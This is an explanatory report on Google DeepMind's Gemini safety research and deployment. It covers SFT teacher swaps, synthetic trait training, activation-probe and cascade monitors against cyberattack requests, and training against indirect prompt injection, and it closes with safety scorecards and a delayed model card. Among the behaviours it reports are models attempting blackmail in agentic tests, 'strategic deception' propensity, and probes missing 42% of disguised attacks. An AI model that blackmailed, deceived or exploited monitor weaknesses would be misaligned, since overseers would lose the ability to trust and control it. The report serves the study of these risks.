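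Blackmail also spread more easily than date confusion. Almost every small group of Gemini responses that the team added to the Olmo data increased blackmail. One group contained just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, all ones that one of the teachers had refused. Strangely, training on Gemini's answers to them made Flash more likely to blackmail someone, which shows how hard it would be to screen training data by eye.

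A low blackmail score can also reflect a lack of ability. Olmo's reasoning hardly ever mentioned that it could blackmail anyone, so the team suspected that the model wasn't capable enough to try. Lack of ability explains little of the change in Flash. After Flash was trained on the Olmo responses, its reasoning mentioned the opportunity only slightly less often, but when it did, Flash was less likely to attempt blackmail.

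Flash expressed less negative emotion when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, but which model had written the responses made no significant difference. Google's prompts may include situations that draw frustrated responses from the teacher, or they may leave open how Gemini should react to repeated criticism. Pre-training also seems to affect distress, because Olmo showed much less of it than Flash after both had trained on the same Olmo data.

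The team called these results preliminary. It hadn't yet tried the experiment closest to Google's problem, which would keep Gemini's own SFT prompts and replace only the responses. It is still fairly clear that a better answer to a troublesome prompt is more useful to Google than no answer. But Google needs a teacher model that can give the better answer, and training on that teacher's answers may introduce other unwanted behaviour.

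### What reinforcement learning may already have done

Because the teacher matters, reinforcement learning may still affect Flash's safety behaviour indirectly, even though it was found to add little directly. The Gemini 3.1 Pro that wrote responses for Flash was a finished model, so anything it had learned in reinforcement learning could reach Flash through SFT.

Suppose an early Gemini model gives unsafe responses to 10% of hostile prompts after SFT, and reinforcement learning reduces this to 3%. Google then uses that model to write SFT examples for its successor, which gives unsafe responses to about 3% of hostile prompts both before and after its own reinforcement learning. Someone who tested only the successor would conclude that reinforcement learning did nothing for safety, even though reinforcement learning on the earlier model produced the whole drop from 10% to 3%.

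Google DeepMind recognises this possibility. It concluded from the swap experiments that developers can give a teacher model a good behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, and then pass it on more easily to later models through SFT.

It is still a hypothesis for Gemini's safety as a whole. Google hasn't published a list of the teachers for Gemini 3, and people wrote some of the SFT examples for earlier generations. The first study also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's reinforcement learning had changed little, so as a teacher it may mostly pass on what it learned from its own SFT. Finding where the behaviour began would mean repeating the comparison on older models, and Google has released results only for the two.

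The 2026 finding and the Gemini 1.0 report could both be right if reinforcement learning improves Gemini's answers in general but leaves its rates of refusal and rule-breaking about where they were after SFT. The Gemini 1.0 report credited RLHF with a clear gain in raters' preferences, but the raters were comparing the overall quality of responses about images, and a response can become clearer or more useful without becoming safer. The two results also come from models more than two years apart.

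Reinforcement learning can affect safety, as it did in Sparrow and in Google's small experiment for the Gemini 4 Argon report.

SFT may also influence what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the strategies a model tries, so a model that starts with a slight preference for one approach may end up relying on it. The reward usually depends on what the model does, not why. Two models could earn the same reward for an honest answer, one because it tends to be honest and the other because it suspects it is being tested, and training would strengthen each model's existing tendency.

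### Teaching good traits

In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team also tried adding good behaviour to Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a short list of traits it wanted the model to have and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate training material about them.

Flash was trained on two kinds of material. Midtraining, an extra stage between pre-training and SFT, used invented Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers describing a world in which Gemini already has the traits. SFT used chats in which an assistant shows the traits.

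Take the trait of keeping to a well-founded opinion when a user merely expresses a different one. The following example is invented, but the steps are the team's:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro thinks of a situation in which the trait matters, such as a user who wants to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and turns it into a prompt. It then checks that the prompt is realistic and would test the trait.
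2. It answers with a description of the trait in its system instructions.
3. In a separate conversation, it revises the answer to show the trait more clearly without making a performance of it.
4. An autorater removes unrealistic or poor examples, and software removes prompts that are too similar to one another.
5. Flash trains on the prompt and the finished answer, without the system instructions.

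The last step matters because Flash has to produce the good answer without being told to. In midtraining, the same trait might appear in a forum post complaining that Gemini wouldn't change its mind about the restaurant and explaining the reasons Gemini gave.

The chats were all single exchanges in which somebody wanted advice on a difficult situation. The team chose four tests that differed from them, to see whether Flash had learned something general:

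| Test | Situation | Difference from the training chats |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | Flash plays a therapist, and another model plays a client with growing delusions | Many turns of sustained pressure |
| ODCV | Flash has a target to meet and a constraint that gets in the way | Flash uses tools to carry out a task |
| Agentic misalignment | Flash handles emails and faces a conflict with its goals or a threat to its autonomy | Many turns, with tools |
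| Audit agents | Another model spends five turns trying to make Flash violate one trait | An opponent that adapts its approach |

The synthetic chats improved Flash's results on all four tests, by amounts the team described as mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of the tests, and its benefits often added to those of the chats. General ability stayed about the same, judging by a coding test and comparisons of ordinary chat responses.

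The audit test is weaker evidence than the other three because the team also used it to refine the method and may have overfitted to it. It preferred to take that risk with the audits because an opponent that changes tactics is harder to overfit to than a fixed set of questions.

The team also tried a form of preference training that gave Flash a rejected answer beside each good one. This method sometimes worked slightly better than SFT but was harder to keep stable, and the researchers decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

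### "What is 1+1?"

In one failed early version, the team wanted Flash to show "appropriate agency", which included asking for clarification when a request was unclear. The team generated many chats in which the assistant did this, and each one was reasonable. After training, however, Flash asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

The examples shown to Flash included many unclear requests followed by a clarifying question and too few clear requests followed by an answer. Always asking for clarification fitted these examples as well as asking only when a request was unclear, and it was a simpler rule. Checking the chats one at a time could not have revealed the mistake.

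The team therefore built a tool to look for patterns across a whole dataset. A language model reads batches of examples and notes recurring features, software merges the notes into a list, and autoraters count how often each feature occurs. Using it, the team found, for instance, that many answers began by reassuring the user about their feelings. The researchers suspected this was making Flash more likely to agree with delusions.

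The team tested this suspicion by deleting the reassuring examples and training again. Flash's use of reassuring openings fell from 26% to 20%, but it did no better on the delusion test, so the suspicion was probably wrong. The team also tried deleting answers that opened with a direct verdict on what the user had said, and Flash's use of those openings fell from 52% to 41%. Most of each habit remained after the deletion, much as date confusion had.

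Poor data could also make Flash look safer than it was. The chats contained no examples of tool use, so some versions of Flash became worse at using tools. A model that can't operate a tool may give a made-up reason for not using it, and ODCV can score this as a principled refusal. Mixing the new chats with Flash's ordinary SFT data helped prevent the problem.

Midtraining was much harder to get right. The team worked for many weeks without a positive result, and Flash often lost general ability. Some versions could list the desired traits when asked about good principles for an AI system, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The documents that eventually worked best came from a longer description of the traits, which explained how to weigh them against one another and when not to follow them.

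### Would the traits last?

The team didn't report running reinforcement learning on its improved Flash, a step that a released model would have to go through. If the first study is right, the traits should mostly survive it. But that study covered habits that Gemini's usual SFT data produces, under a reward designed alongside that data, and a new trait might conflict with the reward. For example, if raters prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, reinforcement learning could weaken the model's tendency to stand by unwelcome opinions.

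The evidence on midtraining is mixed. Tice and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that training on text about well-behaved AI systems made models better aligned, and that the benefit lasted through SFT and DPO. Most of the benefit came from text added in the final 10% of the base model's training, so a developer wouldn't have to repeat the first 90%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

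The version trained on documents about good behaviour still did best on multiple-choice questions close to those documents. On agentic tests, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. In chat, the versions trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. OpenAI suggested that training on documents about alignment might matter more than whether those documents show good or bad behaviour.

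OpenAI's result casts more doubt on Google's midtraining than on its synthetic chats. OpenAI used fiction about AI systems in general, with no chats that showed the desired behaviour, and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Google's results were also stronger for the chats than for the documents. But OpenAI's experiment included a long reinforcement learning stage, which Google's lacked, and most of the documents' effect was gone after that stage.

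None of the methods in these studies is known to have shipped. Google DeepMind said after the first study that it planned to intervene at the SFT stage, but in July 2026 Shah and Farquhar named no released model that had used the results. The synthetic chats look easiest to adopt, since Google already trains every Gemini model on a mixture of SFT examples and could add them without creating a new stage. The Gemini team would still have to find out what else the chats had taught the model.

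## Safety research that runs in production

Some methods from Google DeepMind's safety research run while the public uses Gemini. The best-documented example is a set of activation probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

Google trains Gemini to refuse such requests, but Kramár and colleagues consider current training methods too easy to get around. A company can therefore add a monitor, a separate system that checks each request. If the monitor is a language model about as capable as the chatbot, checking every request could double the cost of the service. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses calculations Gemini has already made.

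### How a probe reads a prompt

As Gemini processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These lists, the model's internal states, reflect what a word means in context. The word "exploit" should produce different numbers in a request to break into a hospital's network than in a sentence about mining.

The researchers recorded the lists from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 3,175 training examples, nearly all short prompts, with a label on each to show whether it was an attack. The simplest probe has one weight for every number in a token's list. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to give the token a score, then averages the scores over the whole prompt:

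mean score = (1/n) × Σⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list for token j, and w is the set of weights. Training adjusts the weights until attacks tend to score above zero and harmless prompts below it. Once the probe is running, Google can choose a threshold and act on any prompt that scores above it.

### A short attack in a long prompt

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects. Someone could put a one-sentence request for an attack among all that code, and the average would hardly change. In this invented example, harmful tokens score 6, all others score −1, and the threshold is 0:

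| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tokens | 20 | 20 |
| Other tokens | 30 | 99,980 |
| Mean score | 1.8 (flagged) | −1.0 (missed) |
| Highest score | 6 (flagged) | 6 (flagged) |

The last row shows the idea behind MultiMax, a type of probe that Kramár and colleagues introduced. It uses the highest-scoring token instead of the average:

MultiMax score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

A small neural network first turns each list xⱼ into a shorter one, yⱼ. The probe has several "heads", each with its own weights vₕ, so different heads can respond to different signs of an attack. The probe adds together each head's highest score anywhere in the prompt, so harmless text can no longer dilute the signal.

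But taking the maximum score also makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A 50-token prompt will almost never cause a false alarm, but a 900,000-token prompt will cause one about 59% of the time.

The researchers therefore chose a compromise for their later experiments. Their selected probe takes a weighted average of the scores in every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 6 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.3, which is below the threshold. The 20-token attack still gives an average of 6.

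The long test prompts combined real code with either a harmful request or an ordinary one:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, a weighted average over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |

An attention probe trained on long prompts also solved the problem, with a slightly lower overall error than the selected probe. But it cost 22 times as much to train, because the internal states for prompts of that length don't fit in the training chips' memory.

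The team also gave the design problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it found designs that also relied on maximums, and the best performed about as well as the selected probe.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe's score also shows how clear a case is. Kramár and colleagues used this to build a cascade, which saves compute by sending only the unclear cases to a classifier that needs more of it. The probe decides alone when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to look for cyberattacks, classifies the prompts in between.

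In the version with the fewest errors, 8% of requests went to Flash. For a million requests, that gives the following split, in which only the middle figure comes from the paper:

| Probe score | Requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | 918,000 | The probe treats them as harmless |
| Between the thresholds | 80,000 | Flash decides |
| Above both thresholds | 2,000 | The probe flags them |

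If one check by Flash costs one unit, checking all million requests with Flash would cost a million units. The probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper, so running it on every request adds less than 100 units. The cascade then costs about 80,100 units, or 8% of the cost of using Flash for everything. An appendix to the paper gives the share of requests going to Flash as about 3%, without explaining the difference. At that share, the cascade would cost about 30,100 units.

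The cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, because each got some cases right that the other got wrong. A cheaper setting still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

### Errors and determined attackers

The test included ordinary requests, attacks, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. These are the results for the selected probe and for two Gemini models that checked requests on their own:

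| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Combined error | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

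The combined error is low because a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash and Pro scored slightly better on this measure than the probe that Kramár and colleagues wrote had outperformed every language model they tested. The probe's advantage is that it performs nearly as well and costs almost nothing to run.

The heavy penalty for false alarms makes sense because attacks are rare. If a million short requests include 1,000 attacks, the selected probe catches about 914 of them but also flags nearly 7,000 innocent requests, so almost nine in ten flagged requests are innocent. Google would frustrate many programmers if it blocked everything the probe flagged, which is another reason to have a more accurate model check doubtful cases.

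Much of what people who defend computer systems ask looks like an attack. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google dealt with this by choosing the users. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that trusted defenders got the model first, through a scheme called the Fairwind Program.

The most worrying result is that the selected probe missed more than two in five disguised attacks, which were requests that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Kramár and colleagues acknowledged that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence, and cited research suggesting that stopping them may be impossible.

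A probe that misses 42% of disguised requests can still hinder an attacker. If an attack needed ten separate requests and the probe's misses were independent, all ten would get through about 0.02% of the time. In practice the misses aren't independent, because an attacker can reuse a disguise that works.

### What is known about the live probes

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "directly informed" the deployment of probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. They thank Google's Gemini Introspection workstream for adding the probes to production and describe the work as a collaboration. The paper has seven authors and names 15 people in the workstream.

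This is a direct account from people who worked on the deployment, but "informed" doesn't tell us how closely the live probes match the published ones. Google hasn't said which design it chose, which products use it, whether a cascade is running or what happens to a user whose request is flagged. It also hasn't published how many attacks the live probes have caught.

Shah and Farquhar write that adding probes was a complex change because it affected many parts of the infrastructure that runs Gemini, which fits the size of the workstream. They also report that ASAT has worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring into AI agents the company uses internally.

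### Tests that became a release procedure

Shah and Farquhar give some of the credit for the probes to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's procedure for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. Because of the framework, Google began work on protections well before it needed them, which gave the teams time to make such a complicated change.

The framework turned research on dangerous abilities into a routine part of releasing a model. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and the fourth, version 3.1, in April 2026. It defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and harmful manipulation. Experimental levels cover models that might undermine human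 control. The framework also sets lower alert thresholds to show when a model may be approaching a critical level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro attempted 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, with tools for running commands and searching the web. It had 75 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. This standard is deliberately generous, since a model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 75 attempts.

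Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts counted them because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. The result put the model above the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 harder challenges that simulate an attack from beginning to end, and it completed none of them. The company concluded that the model was below the critical level and approved its launch, with protections against misuse in place.

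The same procedure now includes a manipulation test on people, in which 610 participants either talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds or read flashcards with arguments on the topic. The chatbots influenced participants significantly more than the flashcards did on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was no more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind (2026) said it based these tests on its published manipulation research.

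Test results affect users through what Google does with them, most clearly in the case of the cyber tests. After Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold in those tests, Google deployed probes against cyber misuse. The Gemini 3 Pro report lists "query filters" among the possible protections but doesn't mention probes, so it is unclear whether the probes were running when that model launched.

Google writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and makes the final decision, which limits how much the procedure can restrain the company. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After Google revised the framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the threshold. Google DeepMind called the new version of the framework better calibrated to real-world harm, but kept its protections in this area anyway. Outsiders have no good way to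 tell whether a revised threshold is more accurate or more lenient.

The procedure also depends much more on what a model can do than on what it tends to do. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in some limited circumstances. Google judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was bad at deception, having passed only one of four stealth tests. This argument is reasonable for one release, but it gets weaker as models improve.

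Google has since extended the framework to less severe risks. According to a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version tracks some abilities before they reach a critical level and requires stronger security against insiders and well-funded groups.

### Training Gemini to ignore hidden instructions

Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist instructions hidden in emails and other material. Unlike the probes and the capability tests, this training changed the model's weights. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how it worked.

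Gemini receives a user's request and the emails it has to summarise as parts of the same text, and it can't perfectly distinguish an instruction it should follow from material it should only read. The researchers built training examples to teach it the difference:

1. They created a wide range of conversations in which Gemini uses tools, such as email, and has access to invented private information.
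2. Automated attackers searched for hidden instructions that worked on Gemini, and produced many thousands of them.
3. For each successful attack, Gemini answered again with a warning in its prompt not to reveal private information.
4. Another model checked the new answers, and the researchers kept only those that did what the user had originally asked.

Google then fine-tuned Gemini on the conversations and the good answers, and added reinforcement learning against similar attacks. The training examples included attacks through email but none through calendar events, so that the calendar could show whether the lesson carried over. Three automated methods then designed new attacks against each model, all meant to steal a user's passport number:

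| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. Resistance carried over to the calendar against two of the methods but hardly at all against TAP. Shi and colleagues think the gains against TAP and Actor-Critic, which write their attacks in ordinary language, were smaller partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

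When the researchers reused attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 against the new model, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They wrote that relying on this easier test alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's security.

Training also worked better with a defence outside the model. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut TAP's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had none of this training, so most of the protection in that case came from the warning. Google can't keep the warning in the prompt all the time, because users sometimes want Gemini to share their information with someone.

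Shi and colleagues say that Google used this procedure to develop Gemini 2.5. This is the clearest known case of Google DeepMind's published safety research being used to train a released model, though the procedure's exact contribution is unknown.

### Why these projects shipped

The successful projects all add little or nothing to the cost of answering a request. A probe adds almost nothing, and resistance to hidden instructions adds nothing once the model is trained. The capability tests are expensive, but Google runs them on selected versions of a model rather than on every conversation.

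They also required few changes to the rest of Gemini. A probe can't make the model worse at Japanese, for example, because it doesn't change the weights. The training against hidden instructions does change them, but it only added data to existing stages. Shi and colleagues didn't alter the rest of the training process or take part in choosing the final model. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with this training matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, which gave the product team some reassurance that the training had done no harm. By contrast, consistency training made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in one test.

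Each project also had people on the product side who wanted it. Probes especially need this support, because a probe works only on the internal states it was trained to read. Google presumably has to train a new one for each new model, so a probe without an owner would stop working at the next release. It probably also helped that failures were easy to recognise. It is clear whether an attacker received a passport number, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a chatbot gave in too easily to a user's opinion.

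### Research that has not shipped

The interpretability researchers who worked on probes had spent years on sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious way to read a model's internal states. A sparse autoencoder is meant to break those states down into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people can recognise, such as a programming language or a threat.

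In August 2024 the DeepMind team's work focused on sparse autoencoders. Shah and Farquhar write that the researchers then tried them on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of their effort elsewhere. The team now chooses problems that matter in practice and measures whether its methods help to solve them. Its Gemma Scope 2 release still includes sparse autoencoders so that outside researchers can study Google's Gemma 3.

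Google knew it wanted to detect cyberattacks and had experts who could label examples, so it could train a probe to detect them directly, without having to explain anything else the model was doing. A sparse autoencoder could still be useful for finding something in a model that nobody thought to look for.

Debate, the method Geoffrey Irving hoped Sparrow would advance, also hasn't reached Gemini, as far as anyone outside Google knows. Most of ASAT's work on supervising very capable systems now consists of experiments with debate. Shah and Farquhar say the team hasn't published them yet, so outsiders can't tell whether debate works well enough to use.

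The team has published theoretical work on one of debate's weaknesses. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones and hide a false step in one of them. The honest opponent knows that something is wrong but can't find it, so the judge may side with the dishonest debater. In the team's proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives a probability for each claim instead of having to find the false step. The dishonest debater must then show which of those probabilities is unreasonable, but it can't because it has made the steps too obscure to check.

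The team also studied how AI can help people check facts, which is closer to what Google's raters do now. Showing raters evidence found by an AI system helped a lot, much as DeepMind had hoped when it put web passages beside Sparrow's answers. When raters also saw the system's reasoning and confidence, they could trust it too much, and their accuracy fell.

Debate is meant for answers that people can't judge without help, and many of Gemini's answers aren't that hard to judge. It would also take more compute than Google's present method, because a single critic can grade a response, while a debate needs two sides and a judge.

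## Reported safety results and what outsiders observed

Google publishes safety scores with most Gemini releases. Nearly all of them measure change from an earlier model, so they show whether Google thinks a model has improved but not how often it still fails. People outside the company have tested the same models in other ways, and some of the worst failures appeared in areas Google's published scores don't cover.

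### How Google scores a model

Google turns its safety policy and its aims for helpfulness into sets of test prompts, which it doesn't publish. The model responds to each prompt, and an autorater judges whether the response breaks the policy. Similar tests score the model's tone and its willingness to answer harmless requests that look risky. Because the tests are automatic, developers can repeat them for every version they train.

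Staff read the responses that the autorater flags. Since Gemini 2.5, Google has repeatedly reported that the losses they reviewed were "overwhelmingly" false alarms or not egregious, but it doesn't define "egregious". Because staff read only flagged responses, they can identify false alarms but not dangerous answers that the autorater passes.

Specialists outside the development team also attack each model by hand. Google usually sums up their results in a phrase, such as "similar or improved safety performance". On child safety, Google says that each model met the thresholds required for launch, but doesn't say what they were.

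### Gemini 2.0 and 2.5

In the Gemini 2.5 report, Google compared each new model with the Gemini 1.5 model of the corresponding size. Minus signs are good in the first three rows, and plus signs are good in the last two:

| Change from Gemini 1.5 | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −14.3% | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Policy violations, other languages | −7.3% | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
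| Policy violations, prompts with images | +4.6% | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Tone | +8.4% | +1.5% | +7.9% | Improved |
| Helpfulness and following instructions | −19.7% | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

These scores fit Google's account of Gemini 2.0 as safer than 1.5 but too quick to refuse. Gemini 2.5 regained the lost helpfulness, but when Google compared 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash with the same older model, 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash on all three safety tests. A Google spokesperson acknowledged in spring 2025 that 2.5 Flash had become less safe with text and images. Google said the declines mostly came from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for creative work such as historical fiction.

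All four models did worse than Gemini 1.5 on prompts with images. Google had found with Gemini 1.0 that safety training on text alone didn't carry over to images, and it evidently hadn't solved the problem two generations later.

Google also published a few absolute rates from automated red teaming, its attacks on Gemini by other copies of Gemini:

| Violations found | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
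|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 38.3% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 43.5% | 24.3% |
| Helpfulness | 9.5% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Users are far less likely than these attackers to get a dangerous answer, since the attackers are trying to get one. The attack results are still useful because they sometimes differ from the fixed test results. On the fixed English test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was hardly any safer than 1.5 Pro, but its dangerous-content violations under attack fell by 44%. Both results could be right if the model became better at refusing to help with weapons and more willing to write hateful dialogue for a novel.

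The two measures of helpfulness are harder to reconcile. Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse than 1.5 Flash on the fixed test but slightly better under automated red teaming. If an outsider saw only one of these measures, their conclusion about whether Gemini 2.0 had become less helpful could depend on which one they saw.

### Gemini 3 and later

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro come from Google DeepMind's model card. Those for later models are in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). All the changes are in percentage points. Only the tone score is better when it rises:

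| Model and comparison | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Tone | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro, November 2025 | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +7.9 | +3.7 |
| 3.1 Pro against 3 Pro, February 2026 | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 3.6 Flash against 3.5 Flash, July 2026 | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash against 3.6 Flash, August 2026 | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
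| 3.8 Flash against 3.7 Flash, September 2026 | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro's gain on text was the largest in the table, but it did worse with images and refused more harmless requests. In its summary, Google DeepMind still wrote that the model "outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro across both safety and tone".

Google DeepMind's wording can make changes of similar size sound different. In July, it wrote that 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor after multilingual violations fell by 5.45 points. In September, when violations rose by 5.4 points, it wrote that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly". That rise affects people who already had less reason to trust safety training developed largely in English.

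Over-refusals rose in all three Flash updates, even though Google DeepMind said it had trained 3.6 Flash to minimise refusals of beneficial requests. The increases are small, and the company still described the rate as low but has not given it.

### What a change leaves out

Suppose three companies each test a new model against its predecessor. All the numbers are invented:

| | Old violation rate | New violation rate | Change in points | Relative change |
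|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 12% | 2% | −10 | −83% |
| Company B | 60% | 50% | −10 | −17% |
| Company C | 0.12% | 0.02% | −0.1 | −83% |

If A and B publish only the change in points, their models look equally improved, but B's new model breaks the rules 25 times as often as A's. If A and C publish only the relative change, their improvements look identical, but A's new model breaks the rules 100 times as often as C's. A reader needs at least one of the actual rates to tell the companies apart.

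A change in percentage points sets a minimum for the higher of the two rates, because neither rate can be below zero. If Gemini 3 Pro's violation rate was 10.4 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, the autorater must have marked at least 10.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses on that test as violations. Likewise, it must have marked at least 5.4% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's responses on the multilingual test. The actual rates could be much higher. They could also overstate the danger to users, because Google DeepMind found that many flagged responses were false alarms and ordinary users don't ask the test questions.

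This reasoning doesn't work for the earlier table, because Google didn't state whether those changes were in percentage points or relative to the old rate.

Adding up the changes from one model to the next doesn't solve the problem either, because Google DeepMind keeps revising its prompts and autoraters. It warns that scores in one card aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. For example, in spring 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than 2.0 Flash on text and 9.6% worse on images. The full report's comparisons with Gemini 1.5 imply gaps between the two models of about 4.5 for text and 1.2 for images. The image gap may have shrunk because Google changed the model, the test or both in between.

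Revising a test is sensible when it contains mistakes or has become too easy. Google could run each new test on several older models and publish all the rates, so that readers could follow progress without Google revealing any prompts.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025, first as an experimental model. For three weeks, people could use it without seeing any safety scores. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), published on 9 April, reported that the release had no model card, which apparently violated promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it had tested the model before release.

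The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 16 April, 22 days after the release. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. That report includes data collected on 16 June, so it came out at least 83 days after the release.

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the first card "meager" and "worrisome". In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, he said the delay and the missing results suggested Google hadn't finished its safety tests before the release. He also offered a less damaging explanation, that Google had finished the tests but now withheld results until a model was available to everyone. Google called the charge that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

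The card also did not mention outside testing at first. Google added a reference to unnamed "third party external testers" on 28 April, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

PauseAI's British branch then organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, which became public on 29 August with the signatures of 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties. They included former defence secretary Des Browne and digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. In the letter, quoted in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the signatories called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that Google wouldn't confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing, and asked for a specific timetable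 for future safety reports.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was meeting its public commitments. The spokesperson said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". But Google also told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after its release on 25 March. UK AISI's tests could therefore have led to later changes but couldn't have influenced the decision to release the model.

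Google didn't dispute the dates, but it did dispute that they amounted to a broken promise. PauseAI itself accused Google of violating the "spirit" of its commitment to assess risks, a weaker charge than violating its terms. The complaint about outside testers was stronger, because companies at Seoul had agreed to explain how governments and others take part in their assessments, and Google took five months to publicly name even one tester.

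### Later releases

Google has since published its cards much closer to the release date:

| Model | First available | Model card |
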